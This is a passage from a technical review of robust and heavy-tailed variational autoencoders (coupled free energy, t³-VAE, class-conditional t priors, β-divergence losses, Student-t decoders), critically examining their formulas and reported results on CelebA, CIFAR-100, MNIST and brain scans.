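where C = Z^(2κ/(1+κ)) and Z is the constant that normalises the prior. As κ goes to zero this becomes the ordinary KL formula. At κ = 1 it simplifies to (π/2)[μ² + (1 − σ)²].

This divergence stays finite as σ shrinks to zero, as does the one in the original coupled VAE. At κ = 1 and μ = 0, it approaches π/2, or about 1.57. In the ten-coordinate version, which treats the coordinates jointly, the total divergence approaches only 0.76 as every σ shrinks to zero. Cao and colleagues had suggested that heavy-tailed latent variables could keep the standard deviations in their model from collapsing. The formula gives little reason to expect that, since it still penalizes very small standard deviations only lightly.

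Since the reconstruction term is still a squared error, an outlying photograph pulls on the decoder much as it would in an ordinary VAE with a Gaussian decoder. (The simplified formula in the paper has a minus sign in front of this term. It must be a slip, because a program that minimised the expression as printed would make the reconstructions worse.)

Nelson and colleagues describe escort sampling as a way to filter extreme outliers from training while keeping the model robust against them. These outliers are extreme latent codes drawn for an image, and training still uses every image. Escort sampling can protect training from the noise of its own sampling, but it does not identify contaminated data or give it less weight.

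### Results on photographs of faces

Nelson and colleagues tested the design on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs. They reduced the images to 128 by 128 pixels and used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The encoder had four convolutional layers, the decoder mirrored it, and the latent space had ten coordinates. The results in the abstract are from after five passes through the data, or about 11,000 parameter updates at their batch size of 64.

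Their main metric is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely one set of images resembles another; lower values are better. A network trained to recognise objects converts each image into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. The FID fits a Gaussian to each set's numbers and measures the distance between the two Gaussians from their means and covariances.

The other metrics in the table below compare the reconstructions with the originals. LPIPS measures perceptual difference with a neural network, and lower is better. MS-SSIM measures structural similarity at several scales and equals 1 for identical images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller error. Precision is the share of reconstructions that resemble real faces, and recall measures how much of the variety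 of real faces the reconstructions cover.

| κ | FID | LPIPS | MS-SSIM | PSNR | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.503 | 0.478 | 14.3 | 0.828 | 0.556 |
| 0.00001 | 15.0 ± 0.7 | 0.460 | 0.596 | 17.6 | 0.822 | 0.569 |
| 0.01 | 15.3 ± 0.6 | 0.579 | 0.323 | 9.3 | 0.753 | 0.491 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 ± 0.6 | 0.461 | 0.595 | 17.6 | 0.838 | 0.566 |
| 1 | 14.9 ± 0.6 | 0.461 | 0.595 | 17.6 | 0.853 | 0.541 |
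| 10 | 15.0 ± 0.7 | 0.460 | 0.594 | 17.6 | 0.825 | 0.588 |
| 100,000 | 15.8 ± 0.1 | 0.473 | 0.587 | 17.3 | 0.838 | 0.513 |

In their abstract, Nelson and colleagues report a 3% improvement in FID over the ordinary VAE. In their table, FID falls from 15.0 to 14.9 at best, a 0.7% improvement, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.9. The table therefore provides no evidence that the coupling improved FID. The metric is also unreliable because they computed it from batches of 64 reconstructions, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, which has about two million distinct entries.

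The differences in PSNR, LPIPS and MS-SSIM are much larger. A PSNR of 14.3 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.19 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and a PSNR of 17.6 to an error of 0.13. These gains are well outside the published standard deviations, but those deviations were calculated over repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs.

These metrics all measure reconstructions, so they provide little information about the faces a model would generate from its prior. At κ = 100,000, a model cannot generate faces in the usual way, by sampling from the prior, because half the draws would lie more than 10^30,000 from the centre, a number too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. One would have to draw codes from another distribution, such as the prior's escort.

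### The gain appears without a heavy tail

The full PSNR gain of 3.3 decibels is already present at κ = 0.00001. A t distribution with this coupling has 100,000 degrees of freedom and is practically indistinguishable from a Gaussian. The coupled divergence is also nearly identical to the ordinary KL term. For an image whose ten codes all have μ = ±1 and σ = 0.1, the two agree to within 0.01%. Neither the heavy tail nor the altered divergence can plausibly explain the gain.

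At κ = 0.01 the gain disappears, and the model does much worse than the ordinary VAE. Its PSNR of 9.3 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.34. If pixel values were spread evenly between black and white, a plain grey rectangle would have an error of only 0.29. The coupling could explain the whole table only if it made reconstruction quality jump between κ = 0 and κ = 0.00001, collapse by 0.01, recover by 0.1 and then stay the same up to 10, which no part of the theory predicts.

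Failed or unlucky training runs would explain the poor results at 0 and 0.01 more simply. The five better models have nearly the same PSNR despite very different tails, which suggests that something they share, such as the ten-number code or the short training, limited their performance.

Another possible explanation is the balance between the two terms of the loss, since a greater weight on reconstruction can improve the images however heavy the tail is. The constants in the reconstruction term depend on the number of values in an image, which is 49,152 for a colour image of this size. For a decoder with scale 1, the formula would multiply the squared error by about 1.7 even at κ = 0.00001. But at κ = 0.1 it would multiply the squared error by only about 0.003, and the PSNR was just as high, so the balance cannot explain the whole pattern if the program used these constants. Nelson and colleagues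 suggest that training may not need the constants, though they had not checked. Training several models at each κ, all with the same weight on the squared error, would separate these explanations.

Nelson and colleagues also cite the lower coupled free energy at κ = 1 as preliminary evidence of robustness. They acknowledge that the metric changes with κ, but argue that a model lacking robustness would tend to score worse as κ rises. The divergence formula does not support their argument, because the coupled divergence can be lower than the ordinary KL term for the same encoder. For codes with μ = ±1 and σ = 0.1, the KL term is 23.1 and the coupled divergence at κ = 1 is 8.4. The training curves at higher κ also had fewer and smaller spikes, which is encouraging for stability, but the scale again differs for each κ.

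### Unused gradients and later work

The "curved geometry" in the title of the 2025 paper refers to the natural gradient, an alternative to ordinary gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent treats a change of 0.01 in σ as equally large everywhere, even though moving σ from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the width of a distribution and moving it from 1 to 1.01 hardly changes it. The natural gradient corrects for this with the Fisher information metric, which measures how much a change in the parameters alters the distribution. Nelson and colleagues derived a version of this metric for the coupled family but did not use it in training, so the CelebA results, which came from models trained with standard gradients, do not test the curved geometry.

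Later work from the group restates the CelebA findings without adding to them. Nelson reports improvements of 10% in LPIPS and 25% in MS-SSIM across couplings from 0.00001 to 100,000. These figures roughly match most rows of the table, but at κ = 0.01 LPIPS was 15% worse and MS-SSIM 32% worse than for the ordinary VAE. Igor Oliveira presented the method to the American Physical Society in 2026, in the talk *Variational Inference with Heavy-Tailed Distributions using the Coupled Free Energy*. The abstract repeats the claim that the model is robust against severe outliers but contains no new measurements, although Nelson and colleagues had planned in 2025 to test robustness with corrupted images.

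Nelson also raises the unresolved question of how to combine the reconstruction loss R with the divergence D. The experiments added them in the ordinary way, but the thermodynamic theory behind the coupled entropy calls for a coupled sum, R + D + κRD. Applying this sum to each image during training would multiply the gradient of R by 1 + κD. If κ = 1 and every σ was 0.1, an image with μ = ±2 in every coordinate would get about three and a half times the weight of one with μ = ±1. Images with unusual codes would have more influence on the decoder, which could help the model reconstruct rare faces but would make it more vulnerable to contaminated training data.

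## How does the t3-VAE use Student's t distributions throughout?

Two years before the coupled free energy was introduced, Kim and colleagues built the t³-VAE, whose prior, encoder and decoder are all Student's t distributions. They tested it much more broadly than the coupled free energy was tested. On simple heavy-tailed data, it reproduced tails that a Gaussian VAE missed. On photographs, it did far better than an ordinary VAE but only slightly better than a β-VAE with a small weight on the KL term. A likely reason is that, according to the published formulas, the t³-VAE's loss is almost the same as such a β-VAE's for inputs with thousands of pixel values.

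### Why a Gaussian prior may be too tight

Kim and colleagues argue that the KL term pulls the codes too strongly towards a Gaussian prior, so the latent space loses structure in the data. They call this over-regularisation.

In one dimension, the log-density of a standard Gaussian falls by 18 between the centre and a code at 6, while that of a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom falls by only 8.4. A heavier tail should therefore let an encoder place unusual images further out with a smaller penalty.

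### One random precision for the code and the image

The model consists of Gaussians that share one random number. It generates an image with n pixel values from a code with m coordinates as follows:

1. Draw λ from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which has mean ν.
2. Draw the code z from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ν/λ in each coordinate.
3. Draw the image x from a Gaussian around the decoder's output μ_θ(z), with variance σ²ν/λ for each pixel value.

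When λ is near ν, this is an ordinary VAE. With ν = 10, about one draw in 110 falls below 2.5, which makes both variances at least four times as large. Since λ is hidden, the probability of a code is an average over all its possible values:

p(z) ∝ ∫ λ^((ν+m)/2 − 1) exp( −(λ/2)(1 + ‖z‖²/ν) ) dλ ∝ (1 + ‖z‖²/ν)^(−(ν+m)/2)

This is a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Including the image in the same integral gives the joint model:

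p(x, z) ∝ [ 1 + ( ‖z‖² + ‖x − μ_θ(z)‖²/σ² )/ν ]^(−(ν+m+n)/2)

Dividing the joint density by p(z) gives the decoder, which is a t distribution with ν + m degrees of freedom. Its squared scale is σ²(1 + ‖z‖²/ν)/(1 + m/ν), which grows with the code's distance from the origin. When a code is far from the origin, λ was probably small, so the image should vary more too. With 64 coordinates and ν = 10, moving a code from a squared distance of 64 to one of 256 makes the decoder's scale 1.9 times as large.

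The encoder is a t distribution with ν + n degrees of freedom. Kim and colleagues took this from a simplified model with a linear decoder, in which the true distribution of z given x has exactly that form.

Earlier VAEs used t distributions in fewer places. The Student-t VAE uses them only in the decoder, the DE-VAE only in the prior, and the VAE-st in the prior and the encoder. All three multiply separate one-dimensional t distributions, so one coordinate can be extreme while the others stay ordinary. In the t³-VAE, by contrast, a small λ makes every coordinate and every pixel more variable at once.

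### From the ELBO to the γ-power loss

The KL divergence between two t distributions has no closed formula. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from another view of the ELBO, which they credit to Han, Zhang and Wu. Picking a training image and then encoding it defines one joint distribution, q(x, z) = p_data(x) q(z|x). The prior and the decoder define another, p(x, z). The two are related by

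KL( q(x, z) ‖ p(x, z) ) = −E[ELBO(x)] − H(p_data),

where H(p_data) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Maximising the average ELBO is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence between the joint distributions.

The next step replaces that KL divergence with the γ-power divergence, which comes from the work of the statistician Shinto Eguchi:

D_γ(q ‖ p) = (1/γ) [ ‖q‖ − ∫ q (p/‖p‖)^γ ], with ‖p‖ = ( ∫ p^(1+γ) )^(1/(1+γ)).

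This divergence is zero only when q and p are equal, and it approaches the KL divergence as γ goes to zero. Like the extra term in a corrected power loss, dividing by ‖p‖ makes the true distribution the best one to report.

Setting γ = −2/(ν+n+m) cancels the exponent of the joint model. Up to a constant, p^γ is then 1 + (‖z‖² + ‖x − μ_θ(z)‖²/σ²)/ν, and averaging this over images and codes requires only averages of squares. The term ‖q‖ still contains the unknown density of the data. An approximation with an error of order γ² moves that density into a constant, and the loss becomes

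L = ½ E[ ‖x − μ_θ(z)‖²/σ² + ‖μ‖² + (ν/(ν+n−2)) tr Σ − c |Σ|^(1/(ν+n+m−2)) ].

Here μ and Σ are the encoder's outputs for x, tr Σ is the sum of the variances in Σ, |Σ| is their product, and c is a constant that depends on ν, n, m and σ. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The other three form the regulariser, and the last of these discourages the variances from collapsing.

Because γ is negative, the divergence is one of the inverse-power losses, which give improbable examples more weight. Training a t decoder with the ordinary log loss would limit the influence of a badly reconstructed image. In the t3-VAE, the power removes that limit by restoring the squared error, so corrupted photographs keep their full influence on the decoder, as they do under the coupled free energy.

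The new loss also no longer gives a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. Kim and colleagues reply that the ELBO can also be read as a divergence between joint distributions, which is how they treat it. They add that, according to Fujisawa and Eguchi (2008), minimising divergences of this type gives asymptotically efficient estimates, which make nearly the best possible use of a large sample. This is a reasonable defence of the loss as a way to fit a model, but the loss doesn't show how probable an image is under the model. Anyone who needs that probability would have to estimate it separately, for example by importance weighting.

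### What ν controls

Rearranging the loss gives the squared error plus α times a γ-power divergence from the encoder's distribution to an "alternative prior". This prior is a t distribution centered at the origin, with scale τ and ν + n degrees of freedom. Kim and colleagues also draw codes from it, rather than from the original prior, when they generate new images.

The parameter ν sets both α and τ. As ν goes to infinity, both approach 1 and the model becomes the Gaussian VAE. As ν goes to 2, both go to zero in theory, and the model becomes a plain autoencoder with no regularisation. In practice, how much ν changes τ depends on the size of the input. For one-dimensional data with σ = 1 and a one-dimensional code, the formula gives τ = 0.92 at ν = 18 and 0.04 at ν = 2.1. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 values, τ is 0.24 at both values of ν. Kim and colleagues present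 this insensitivity as an advantage, since ν then needs little tuning.

At that size, the same formulas give the encoder and the alternative prior more than 12,000 degrees of freedom, so both are practically Gaussian. With σ = 1, α and τ² are both about 1/(2πe), or 0.059, for any ν. Dividing every code by τ turns the alternative prior into a standard Gaussian without changing the KL divergence, and the γ-power divergence is nearly equal to the KL divergence when γ is this small. The loss is therefore very close to that of a Gaussian β-VAE with β = 0.06.

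This calculation also changes the explanation of how the model relieves over-regularisation. The t³-VAE reduces the penalty on precise codes, meaning those with a small standard deviation. It does not reduce the penalty on distant codes, because the term for the centre of a code, ½‖μ‖², is the same as in the Gaussian VAE for every ν. A standard deviation of 0.1 in one coordinate adds 1.8 nats to the minimum penalty in the Gaussian VAE and about 0.03 nats in the t³-VAE for images.

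### Tests on synthetic heavy-tailed data

With one- and two-dimensional data, the tails are really heavy. Kim and colleagues drew 200,000 training values from a mixture of two t distributions with five degrees of freedom, centred at −2 and 2, and generated 500,000 values from each trained model. The Gaussian VAE and the β-VAE produced no values beyond ±10, where about 140 of 500,000 draws from the true mixture would fall.

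They then used the maximum mean discrepancy test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. A p-value below 0.05 means that the generated values are distinguishable from the real ones. Because the test is insensitive to tails, they repeated it on the tails alone, beyond ±6. The second dataset had two dimensions linked by a wavy curve, with tails that began at a distance of 10 from the origin. The table gives the p-values for the best setting of each model:

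| Model | 1D, all data | 1D, left tail | 1D, right tail | 2D, left tail | 2D, right tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t³-VAE | 0.322 | 0.377 | 0.693 | 0.214 | 0.213 |
| Gaussian VAE | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.004 | <0.001 |
| β-VAE | 0.614 | 0.011 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.015 |
| Student-t VAE | 0.587 | 0.291 | 0.114 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| DE-VAE | 0.943 | 0.424 | 0.814 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| VAE-st | <0.001 | 0.953 | 0.643 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

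In one dimension, the Student-t VAE and the DE-VAE also passed, so the test shows the value of heavy tails in general rather than of the t³-VAE in particular. In two dimensions, only the t³-VAE passed in both tails, which supports using a shared precision. But it did so only at ν = 30 and failed in the right tail at 40, 50, 60 and 70. In one dimension, it passed at 18 and 21 and failed on the full data at 9, 12 and 15. ν therefore needs careful tuning for small inputs.

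### Tests on faces and unbalanced photographs

For CelebA, Kim and colleagues cropped the photographs, reduced them to 64 by 64 pixels and trained each model with 64 latent coordinates for 50 passes over the training data. For CIFAR-100, they removed training images to make the class sizes very unequal. The imbalance ratio ρ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better, at the settings they selected. They included the VAE-st only in the synthetic tests.

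| Model | CelebA, reconstruction | CelebA, bald people only | CelebA, generation | CIFAR-100, ρ = 1 | CIFAR-100, ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t³-VAE | 39.4 | 66.5 | 50.6 | 97.5 | 128.7 |
| β-VAE | 40.4 | 69.3 | 51.8 | 114.0 | 160.6 |
| Gaussian VAE | 57.9 | 85.8 | 64.7 | 256.1 | 287.3 |
| DE-VAE | 58.9 | 89.6 | 58.9 | 219.4 | 258.5 |
| Student-t VAE | 78.4 | 112.0 | 82.3 | 259.5 | 333.4 |

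(The CIFAR-100 columns are for reconstruction. The appendix of the paper lists 79.6 for the Gaussian VAE's generated faces and gives 64.7 to a variant with a wider prior, so one of the two tables must have swapped them.)

The t³-VAE had the lowest FID in every column. Its lead over the β-VAE was larger for rare features, at 2.8 points for bald people and 3.9 for people with grey hair, compared with 1.0 overall. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the heavy tails. However, the tables give only one value per setting, and the four t³-VAEs with different ν ranged from 39.4 to 40.4 on reconstruction, a spread as large as the overall lead.

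A Gaussian explanation fits the CelebA results about as well. The best β among those tried was 0.05, close to the 0.06 at which the two losses nearly coincide if both models use σ = 1. Very small values of β were deliberately excluded because a β-VAE then approaches a plain autoencoder, which reconstructs well but generates badly. However, the CIFAR-100 search stopped at β = 0.1, before reaching the setting most like the t3-VAE and while the β-VAE's FID was still falling quickly. At ρ = 1, the FID went from 179.5 to 142.1 to 114.0 as β dropped from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.1.

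The strongest evidence for the t³-VAE is that its advantage over the β-VAE grows with class imbalance (ρ). Between ρ = 1 and ρ = 100, its FID rose by 31 points and the β-VAE's by 47. On the rarest tenth of the classes at ρ = 100, the t³-VAE scored 170.9 and the β-VAE 199.0. These experiments test rare classes in clean data, with no corrupted or out-of-distribution images.

### A separate prior for each class

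Under a single prior, common classes take up most of the latent space, even if the prior has a heavy tail. *Heavy-Tailed Class-Conditional Priors for Long-Tailed Generative Modeling* (Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each class its own t prior with a learned centre. The resulting model, C-t³-VAE, needs class labels. Its training objective averages the loss within each class and sums these averages with equal weights, and generation samples every class equally often.

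They trained on unbalanced data and measured generated images against balanced test sets. Their results include SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and a CelebA task that separates people with a moustache from the rest (ρ = 25). In the table, "conditional" means one prior per class, and every model has a tuned weight β on its regulariser unless the table says otherwise. The values are FIDs:

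| Model | SVHN, ρ = 100 | CIFAR-100, ρ = 100 | CelebA, moustache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian VAE, β = 1 | 93.9 | 163.7 | 110.6 |
| Gaussian VAE | 47.1 | 122.6 | 104.6 |
| t³-VAE, β = 1 | 57.1 | 136.6 | 105.8 |
| t³-VAE | 51.6 | 109.1 | 105.9 |
| Conditional Gaussian VAE | 48.4 | 114.9 | 98.4 |
| C-t³-VAE | 44.0 | 103.3 | 95.8 |

The original t³-VAE, with β = 1, easily beat the ordinary VAE but did worse than a Gaussian VAE with a tuned β on all three datasets. This is consistent with the view that much of its advantage on images comes from weaker regularisation. With both models tuned, the t³-VAE did better on CIFAR-100 and worse on the other two datasets.

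Among the conditional models, the t version was better by 2.5 to 11.6 points. The comparison slightly favours it, because Bouayed and colleagues also tuned τ, the spread of the codes used for generation, while their Gaussian models drew codes with a fixed standard deviation of 1. On SVHN, Gaussian priors remained competitive below an imbalance ratio of about 5, and the t priors did better above it. Class-by-class results on CIFAR-100 show one cause of the t version's advantage, which is that the conditional Gaussian VAE often produced realistic images but covered almost none of the variety within a class.

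Equal class weights help only if the rare images are genuine. At ρ = 100, one image from the smallest class carries 100 times the weight of one from the largest, so a wrong label there would do far more damage. Bouayed and colleagues did not test contaminated data.

### Rare classes with several types of input

*Multimodal Deep Generative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Imbalance* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) adapts the γ-power loss to classification when most labels are missing and each example combines several types of data, such as a photograph and a recipe. Each type has its own encoder, and the model multiplies the encoders' distributions to obtain one shared code. The measure of interest is accuracy on the half of the classes with the fewest training examples.

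In one experiment, each example paired a handwritten digit with a house number of the same value, and only 10% of the examples had labels. At an imbalance of 100, accuracy on the rare classes was 59.1% with t distributions and 53.3% with Gaussians in an otherwise similar model. At an imbalance of 50, the figures were 71.3% and 65.7%. The gains over competing methods were much larger on photographs and recipes of 101 dishes at an imbalance of 10, where accuracy on the rare classes was 38.4%, against 24.3% for the best competitor. At an imbalance of 100, it was only 6.0%, against 4.1%.

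The model also performed fairly well with missing inputs. When Yoon and Kim removed either the digit or the house number from half the training examples, accuracy on the rare classes fell by 2.4 points at an imbalance of 50. They attribute this result to the heavy-tailed prior, although the separate encoders are what allow training on incomplete examples.

Even the digit encoder's t distribution has more than 790 degrees of freedom, so it is nearly Gaussian. The comparison with Gaussians did not include a Gaussian model with a smaller weight on the KL term, so any difference could come from heavy tails or from weaker regularisation. The experiments also did not include the t³-VAE, corrupted examples or out-of-distribution inputs.

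### Learning from noisy images

*Pro-t-VaDE* (Xu, Xing and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a test of outliers. Its model groups images into clusters and decodes the centre of each cluster into a typical example, or prototype. Each cluster has a t prior, again built from a Gaussian with a random precision. Here the precision affects only the code, not the pixels, and the encoder remains Gaussian. Averaging over the precision in closed form gives a true ELBO, so this model has the likelihood bound that the t³-VAE lacks. It also learns a separate ν for each cluster.

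Xu and colleagues added Cauchy noise to the images, which occasionally changes a pixel by a very large amount. Averaged over seven noise levels, the model assigned 79.8% of MNIST digits to the right cluster, compared with 72.7% for the best competitor. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it assigned 55.5% correctly, compared with 39.0%. Over five random seeds, the average gain was 7.9 points on MNIST (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.6) and 11.6 points on Fashion-MNIST (3.2 to 20.0).

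On MNIST, the learned ν fell from about 10 on clean images to about 4 at the highest noise level, as expected if heavier tails were accommodating the noise. On Fashion-MNIST, ν rose with noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that ν starts low there because the clothing clusters are already so varied, and that ignoring the noisiest images then makes the clusters tighter.

They also trained on brain scans from 253 older people, some of whom had Alzheimer's disease. The clusters were better separated than every competitor's, but the prototypes were not always closer to those from clean scans. At the highest noise level, the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 20.0 decibels, compared with 19.8 for the Gaussian version. At the lowest noise level, a diffusion-based competitor scored 2.1 decibels higher.

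These tests use noisy images, not a training set with a few foreign items. The model's protection is also limited, because the heavy tails reduce an outlier's pull on the cluster centre but leave its full reconstruction error in the loss.

### An uncertainty score from a random mean and variance

*ELVAE* (Wang, 2026) uses a similar construction to measure uncertainty. For each latent coordinate, the encoder outputs four numbers that define a distribution over the mean and variance of the code. Averaging over both gives a t distribution. The uncertainty score is the variance of the mean, which is higher when the code's location is less certain.

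Wang tested the score by shifting codes at random, by amounts proportional to their scores, and counting how often a separate classifier changed its label for the decoded image. In one MNIST run, the label changed for 6.6% of shifts in the highest-scoring fifth of the images and 3.6% in the lowest-scoring fifth. Much of this difference arose because the higher-scoring images received larger shifts. The ratio between the two groups' rates averaged 1.98 over three runs, but it dropped to 1.33 when all images of a class received shifts of the same typical size. On Fashion-MNIST it dropped from 1.66 to 1.16.

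Wang reports that the score predicts individual failures poorly. For predicting which correctly classified images would be misclassified after a shift, the AUROC was 0.57 on MNIST and 0.58 on Fashion-MNIST. For predicting which images the classifier would get wrong without any shift, it was 0.54 on MNIST and 0.47 on Fashion-MNIST, where the classifier made fewer errors on images with high scores. Plain reconstruction error did better, with 0.63 and 0.62.

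The score also calls for caution because different combinations of the four numbers give exactly the same distribution of codes, so reconstruction cannot determine how much of the total variance belongs to the mean. In theory, the prior determines that share. Wang therefore presents the score as a measure of sensitivity to shifts in the code and advises against using it as a general measure of quality. The experiments used ordinary test images, none deliberately rare or corrupted, and *ELVAE*, like the other four papers, contains no test on foreign inputs.

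## How can a variational autoencoder learn from data that contain outliers?

When some of the training data are outliers, a VAE has to learn from the rest without labels that identify the outliers. Most remedies reduce the influence of examples that the model fits badly. They change the training loss, use a heavy-tailed decoder or add a separate distribution to account for the outliers. Tests on contaminated images and tabular data suggest that this often works, although some of the reported gains may have other causes. The remedies can also reduce the influence of rare but genuine examples, which the model may fit as badly as corrupted ones.

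### From a robust divergence to a robust VAE

In 2017, Futami and colleagues used the β-divergence in place of the KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimises, and left the KL term of the ELBO unchanged. They applied the method to neural networks for regression and classification, inferring a probability distribution over each network's parameters. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, they proved that a single outlier has a bounded influence on this distribution, whereas its influence is unbounded under ordinary variational inference.

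Akrami and colleagues made the same replacement in a VAE, where the distribution is over the codes z. The reconstruction loss for an image x becomes the β-cross-entropy:

H_β(x) = −((β+1)/β) ( p(x|z)^β − 1 ) + ∫ p(y|z)^(β+1) dy

This is the corrected power loss with s = β, apart from a factor of 1 + β. Its normalising term is the integral over every possible image y.

For black-and-white images, let p_d be the decoder's probability that pixel d is on. The β-cross-entropy is then

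−((β+1)/β) ( Π_d [ x_d p_d^β + (1 − x_d)(1 − p_d)^β ] − 1 ) + Π_d [ p_d^(β+1) + (1 − p_d)^(β+1) ].

The published formula has a misplaced bracket in the last product, which makes the product equal 1 whatever the decoder outputs. If the training code contained the same error, the loss had no correction. The effect would have been small, because at β = 0.005 the first part of the formula can vary by 201 and the last product by less than 1.

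For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed standard deviation σ, the normalising term is a constant, since moving a Gaussian's centre does not change the integral. With D pixel values and a reconstruction x̂, the loss is, up to that constant,

−((β+1)/β) ( (2πσ²)^(−βD/2) exp( −(β/2σ²) ‖x − x̂‖² ) − 1 ).

### Whole images or single features

In both formulas, the power applies to the probability of the whole image, so all its pixels share one weight, p(x|z)^β. At β = 0.005, a digit with a log loss of 90 nats has a weight of 0.64. If the decoder reconstructs a noise image as a clear digit, it might give half the pixels' actual values a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.05. The log loss is then about 1,200 nats and the weight is 0.003, about 1/250 of the digit's weight.

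The KL term keeps its full weight for every image. When an image's reconstruction term is strongly discounted, the KL term therefore dominates the encoder's training on that image and moves the encoder's distribution towards the prior. The decoder then receives an ordinary code and produces an ordinary-looking image, whatever the input was.

If all the pixels in an image share one weight, a few dead pixels reduce the influence of all the good ones. This matters even more for tables, where a row may contain one typing error among dozens of correct entries. *Robust Variational Autoencoder for Tabular Data with Beta Divergence* (2020) extends the loss to categorical features and sums a separate β-loss for each feature. Suppose a row has nine entries with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.0001, and β is 0.2. A shared weight would be 0.11. With separate weights, each good entry gets a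 weight of 0.96 and the bad one gets 0.16.

### Experiments with contaminated images

Akrami and colleagues trained the robust VAE, with β = 0.005, on a version of MNIST in which a tenth of the training images were noise. The model turned the noise images into something like digits instead of reproducing them, and the noise hardly changed how it arranged the digits in the latent space.

In the next experiment, Akrami and colleagues replaced some of the digits with letters from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST. Letters are a harder test because their strokes resemble those of digits. The researchers measured the ratio of reconstruction error on letters to error on digits, which is high when the model has learned the digits but not the letters. Any β below 0.01 worked about equally well when the training set contained few letters, but only values close to 0.01 worked well when it contained many.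 They ran a similar test on Fashion-MNIST, with shoes as the normal images and other items as outliers. The robust VAE's reconstruction error detected outliers better than the ordinary VAE's at every contamination level, and the difference grew with the share of outliers.

The last experiments used brain scans of 119 people from a study of brain injury, with 20 slices per person. The researchers trained the models on scans from 107 people and tested them on scans from the other 12. They added bright artificial lesions to a tenth of the images, or blanked out lines five pixels thick. In pixel-by-pixel detection, the ordinary VAE had an AUROC of 0.20 and the robust one had 0.85.

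A value of 0.20 means that the ordinary VAE usually reproduced the abnormal pixels more accurately than the normal ones. Reversing its score would have given 0.80, so its errors were almost as informative as the robust model's, but a user without labelled examples would not know to reverse it. Akrami and colleagues also used real stroke lesions, training on 21 patients and testing on three. The robust VAE again left the lesions out of its reconstructions, but the image quality was poorer, which the researchers attribute to the small and varied dataset.

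For the Gaussian version, the published settings make it unclear whether the gains came from giving outliers less weight. The best β on Fashion-MNIST was 0.0007, with σ = 1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, an image whose squared error was 100 larger than another's would have had only 3% less weight. Even an image with every pixel completely wrong would have kept 76% of the weight of a perfect reconstruction. The factor (2πσ²)^(−βD/2) also multiplied every image's reconstruction weight by about 0.60, which has the same effect as multiplying the KL term by 1.7.

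The Gaussian version may therefore have worked mostly by constraining the latent space. Senellart and colleagues found that this constraint improves anomaly detection in β-VAEs even without a robust loss. Training a β-VAE with a KL weight of 1.7 on the same contaminated images would test this explanation. The explanation applies much less to the black-and-white experiments, where the loss could give outliers much less weight.

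### Choosing β without knowing the outliers

The robust VAE behaves like an ordinary one if β is too small, and normal images lose their influence along with the outliers if β is too large. An untrained decoder gives each pixel a probability of about 0.5, so every 784-pixel image starts with a log loss of about 543 nats. Each image's initial weight is therefore 0.07 at β = 0.005, 0.004 at β = 0.01 and 0.00002 at β = 0.02. At β = 0.02, the KL term dominates the loss almost completely from the start, and the model may never learn to use its codes. This may be why performance on digits and letters fell at every contamination level once β exceeded 0.01.

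Users normally don't know which training images are outliers, so they can't compare the model's errors on outliers and normal images. Akrami and colleagues suggest choosing β by feeding the trained model artificial noise images and comparing their reconstructions with images generated from the prior. At a good β, the reconstructions resemble the generated images because the model maps outliers to the same latent codes as normal images. On Fashion-MNIST, the two sets of images still looked different at β = 0.0003 and became indistinguishable at 0.0007. At 0.0009, the model produced the same picture for every input. The usable range was narrow, and finding it required visual judgement.

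The tabular version selects β by AUROC on a validation set, which requires some labelled anomalies. Its test results on three network traffic datasets are presented as curves. The later journal article, *A robust variational autoencoder using beta divergence* (2022), describes β as "automatically-adjusted" and also covers categorical data.

### A decoder with heavy tails

Changing the decoder's distribution can also limit the influence of large errors. *Student-t Variational Autoencoder for Robust Density Estimation* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2018) addresses a problem that occurs even without deliberate contamination. Many Gaussian decoders predict a variance σ² as well as a mean μ, and the log loss contains the term (x − μ)²/(2σ²). If the predicted variance is tiny, even a small error adds a lot to the loss. With σ = 0.001, an error of 0.01 adds 50 nats.

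Takahashi and colleagues saw this happen on records of email traffic, where some clusters of points had very little spread. The training loss jumped sharply on the 983rd pass through the data, mainly because of points with small predicted variances. Their solution gives the precision, 1/σ², a Gamma distribution that depends on z, and averages over it. The result is a Student's t distribution for each feature:

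p(x|z) ∝ ( 1 + λ(x − μ)²/ν )^(−(ν+1)/2)

The decoder outputs the centre μ, the precision λ and the degrees of freedom ν. For a residual r = x − μ and λ = 1, differentiating the log loss gives a pull on the centre of

(ν + 1) r / (ν + r²).

For a Gaussian with variance 1, the pull is simply r. The table compares the two and adds a Gaussian decoder trained with the β-loss, leaving out a constant factor:

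| Residual | Gaussian | Student's t, ν = 3 | Gaussian with β-loss, β = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.001 |

With ν = 3, the pull is strongest at a residual of about 1.7 and then falls slowly, roughly as 4/r. Under the β-loss it falls much faster, so a distant point has practically no effect. But training with the t decoder still maximises a true ELBO, and the network learns ν from the data, so the user has no robustness parameter to tune.

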